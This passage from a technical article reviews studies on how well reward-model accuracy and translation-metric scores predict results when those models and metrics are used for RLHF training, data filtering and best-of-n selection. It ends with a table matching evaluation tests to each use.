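where V(x) is the average reward of outputs that the policy writes for prompt x. For example, if the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4, ordinary accuracy counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy counts an error if the policy's average is 0.3, but not if it is 0.6. The measure therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and a developer has to sample outputs from the policy to calculate it.

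Shang and colleagues tested the measure with 13 reward models and four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model against each reward model three times and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to bring the gain closer to the best achievable. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to generate did not consistently help.

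Even so, the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to differ significantly from zero, so none of these measures was a reliable predictor.

These correlations are much lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. A likely reason is that their ten reward models differed only in label noise, which lowers both accuracy and the gain from training. The 13 reward models here differed in many other ways that affect training.

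The formula also has two weaknesses. It doesn't penalize a low score for the preferred answer, even when that answer is excellent and the policy needs to learn it. If a reward model overrates the policy's own outputs, V(x) may also exceed the scores of all the rejected answers. Harm-aware accuracy is then 100%, however badly the reward model ranks the answers. A developer should therefore report harm-aware accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy.

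Shang and colleagues see two wider obstacles to better tests. Rankings contain little information about how much better one answer is than another, and benchmarks often lack the prompts and answers that matter in training.

### Filtering depends on a threshold

Developers also use metrics to filter training data, keeping every text that scores above some threshold. In *Beyond Correlation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested translation metrics separately for filtering and for re-ranking, which in translation means choosing the best of several candidates. They used Chinese-to-English translations in which professional annotators had marked errors. Most major errors subtract 5 points and most minor ones subtract 1, so a flawless translation scores 0.

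For filtering, they counted a translation as good if it scored at least −4 and as perfect if it scored at least −1. They measured precision, the share of kept translations that were good, and recall, the share of good translations that the metric kept. They combined the two in an F-score that gives precision twice the weight of recall. For re-ranking, they measured how often a metric's top choice among 15 translations was the annotators' top choice or tied for it.

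| Metric | F-score, good | F-score, perfect | Picked a best translation | Average score of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 81.6 | 67.1 | 42.6% | −2.30 |
| COMET-QE-MQM | 78.7 | 65.2 | 33.5% | −3.59 |
| COMET-QE | 77.6 | 62.4 | 37.4% | −2.66 |
| Random baseline | 72.8 | 52.2 | 29.0% | −3.74 |

COMET-QE-MQM was better than COMET-QE at both filtering tasks but much worse at re-ranking. There, COMET-QE achieved about 35% of the possible gain from random picks to the annotators' own top choices (which averaged −0.67), and COMET-QE-MQM only about 5%. A developer who chose between them by their filtering scores would pick the wrong one for best-of-n.

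Perrella and colleagues conclude from lower F-scores that metrics are worse at identifying perfect translations than good ones. But perfect translations are also rarer, so accepting every translation gives a precision of 64% for good translations and 42% for perfect ones. GEMBA-MQM raises these figures to 82% and 64%, a gain of 18 points for good translations and 22 for perfect ones. The lower F-scores alone therefore don't show that metrics get worse among the best translations.

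Filtering has another weakness that best-of-n doesn't share, because it depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. The best threshold for MetricX-23-QE-XL was −3.57 on the 2023 data but −5.45 on the 2022 data. Applying the 2022 threshold to the 2023 translations lowered precision from 78% to 73% for good translations and from 67% to 56% for perfect ones. The researchers recommend setting thresholds on as much annotated data as possible.

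The re-ranking test is also an imperfect substitute for best-of-n, because each of the 15 translations came from a different system. Best-of-n usually draws all its candidates from one system, so they are likely to be more alike.

### Matching the test to the use

The table lists a suitable test for each use. For selection, the most direct measure is recovery at the planned n, and within-prompt correlation is a useful substitute when there are too few candidates to measure recovery. Training needs several checks, including accuracy in the top region and reward variance, because no single number has reliably predicted training results. A short trial run with human ratings is still the best final check, and developers should repeat the ratings as the policy changes.

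| Use | Outputs to sample | Statistic to report | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems | Answers from every system to the same prompts | Agreement between the rankings of systems by average score and by average human rating | Weak discrimination between individual answers |
| Filtering data | A random sample of the data that needs filtering | Precision and recall at the planned threshold | New data for which the threshold is wrong |
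| Best-of-n | At least n answers per prompt from the model in use | Recovery at each n up to the planned one | Rare, overrated outputs that appear only at larger n |
| Training | Answers from the current policy, including its highest-scoring ones, with new samples as it changes | Accuracy in the top region and in the weakest domain, reward variance, and human ratings from a trial run | Outputs that the policy doesn't yet write |
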